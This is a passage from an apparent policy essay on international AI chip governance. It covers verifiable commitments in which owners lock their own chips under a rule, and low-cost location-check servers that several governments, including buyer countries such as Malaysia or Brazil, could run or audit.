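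Governments could also begin without handing over any keys. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments in which an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and others can verify the lock. The United States and China could each do this with a small share of their chips, check the result and then add more, so neither would risk much at any stage.

Location checks would be an even smaller first step. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check chips worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. Several governments could run some of the servers, and chips could accept an answer from any of them, so that no single country could make a chip look missing. CSET's plan gives buyers' governments no say in who runs the servers, but Congress could let Malaysia or Brazil run a few, or at least audit the results, without changing who needs a licence. Washington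 would give up very little, and Malaysia would have its own evidence if US officials accused its data centers of losing chips.
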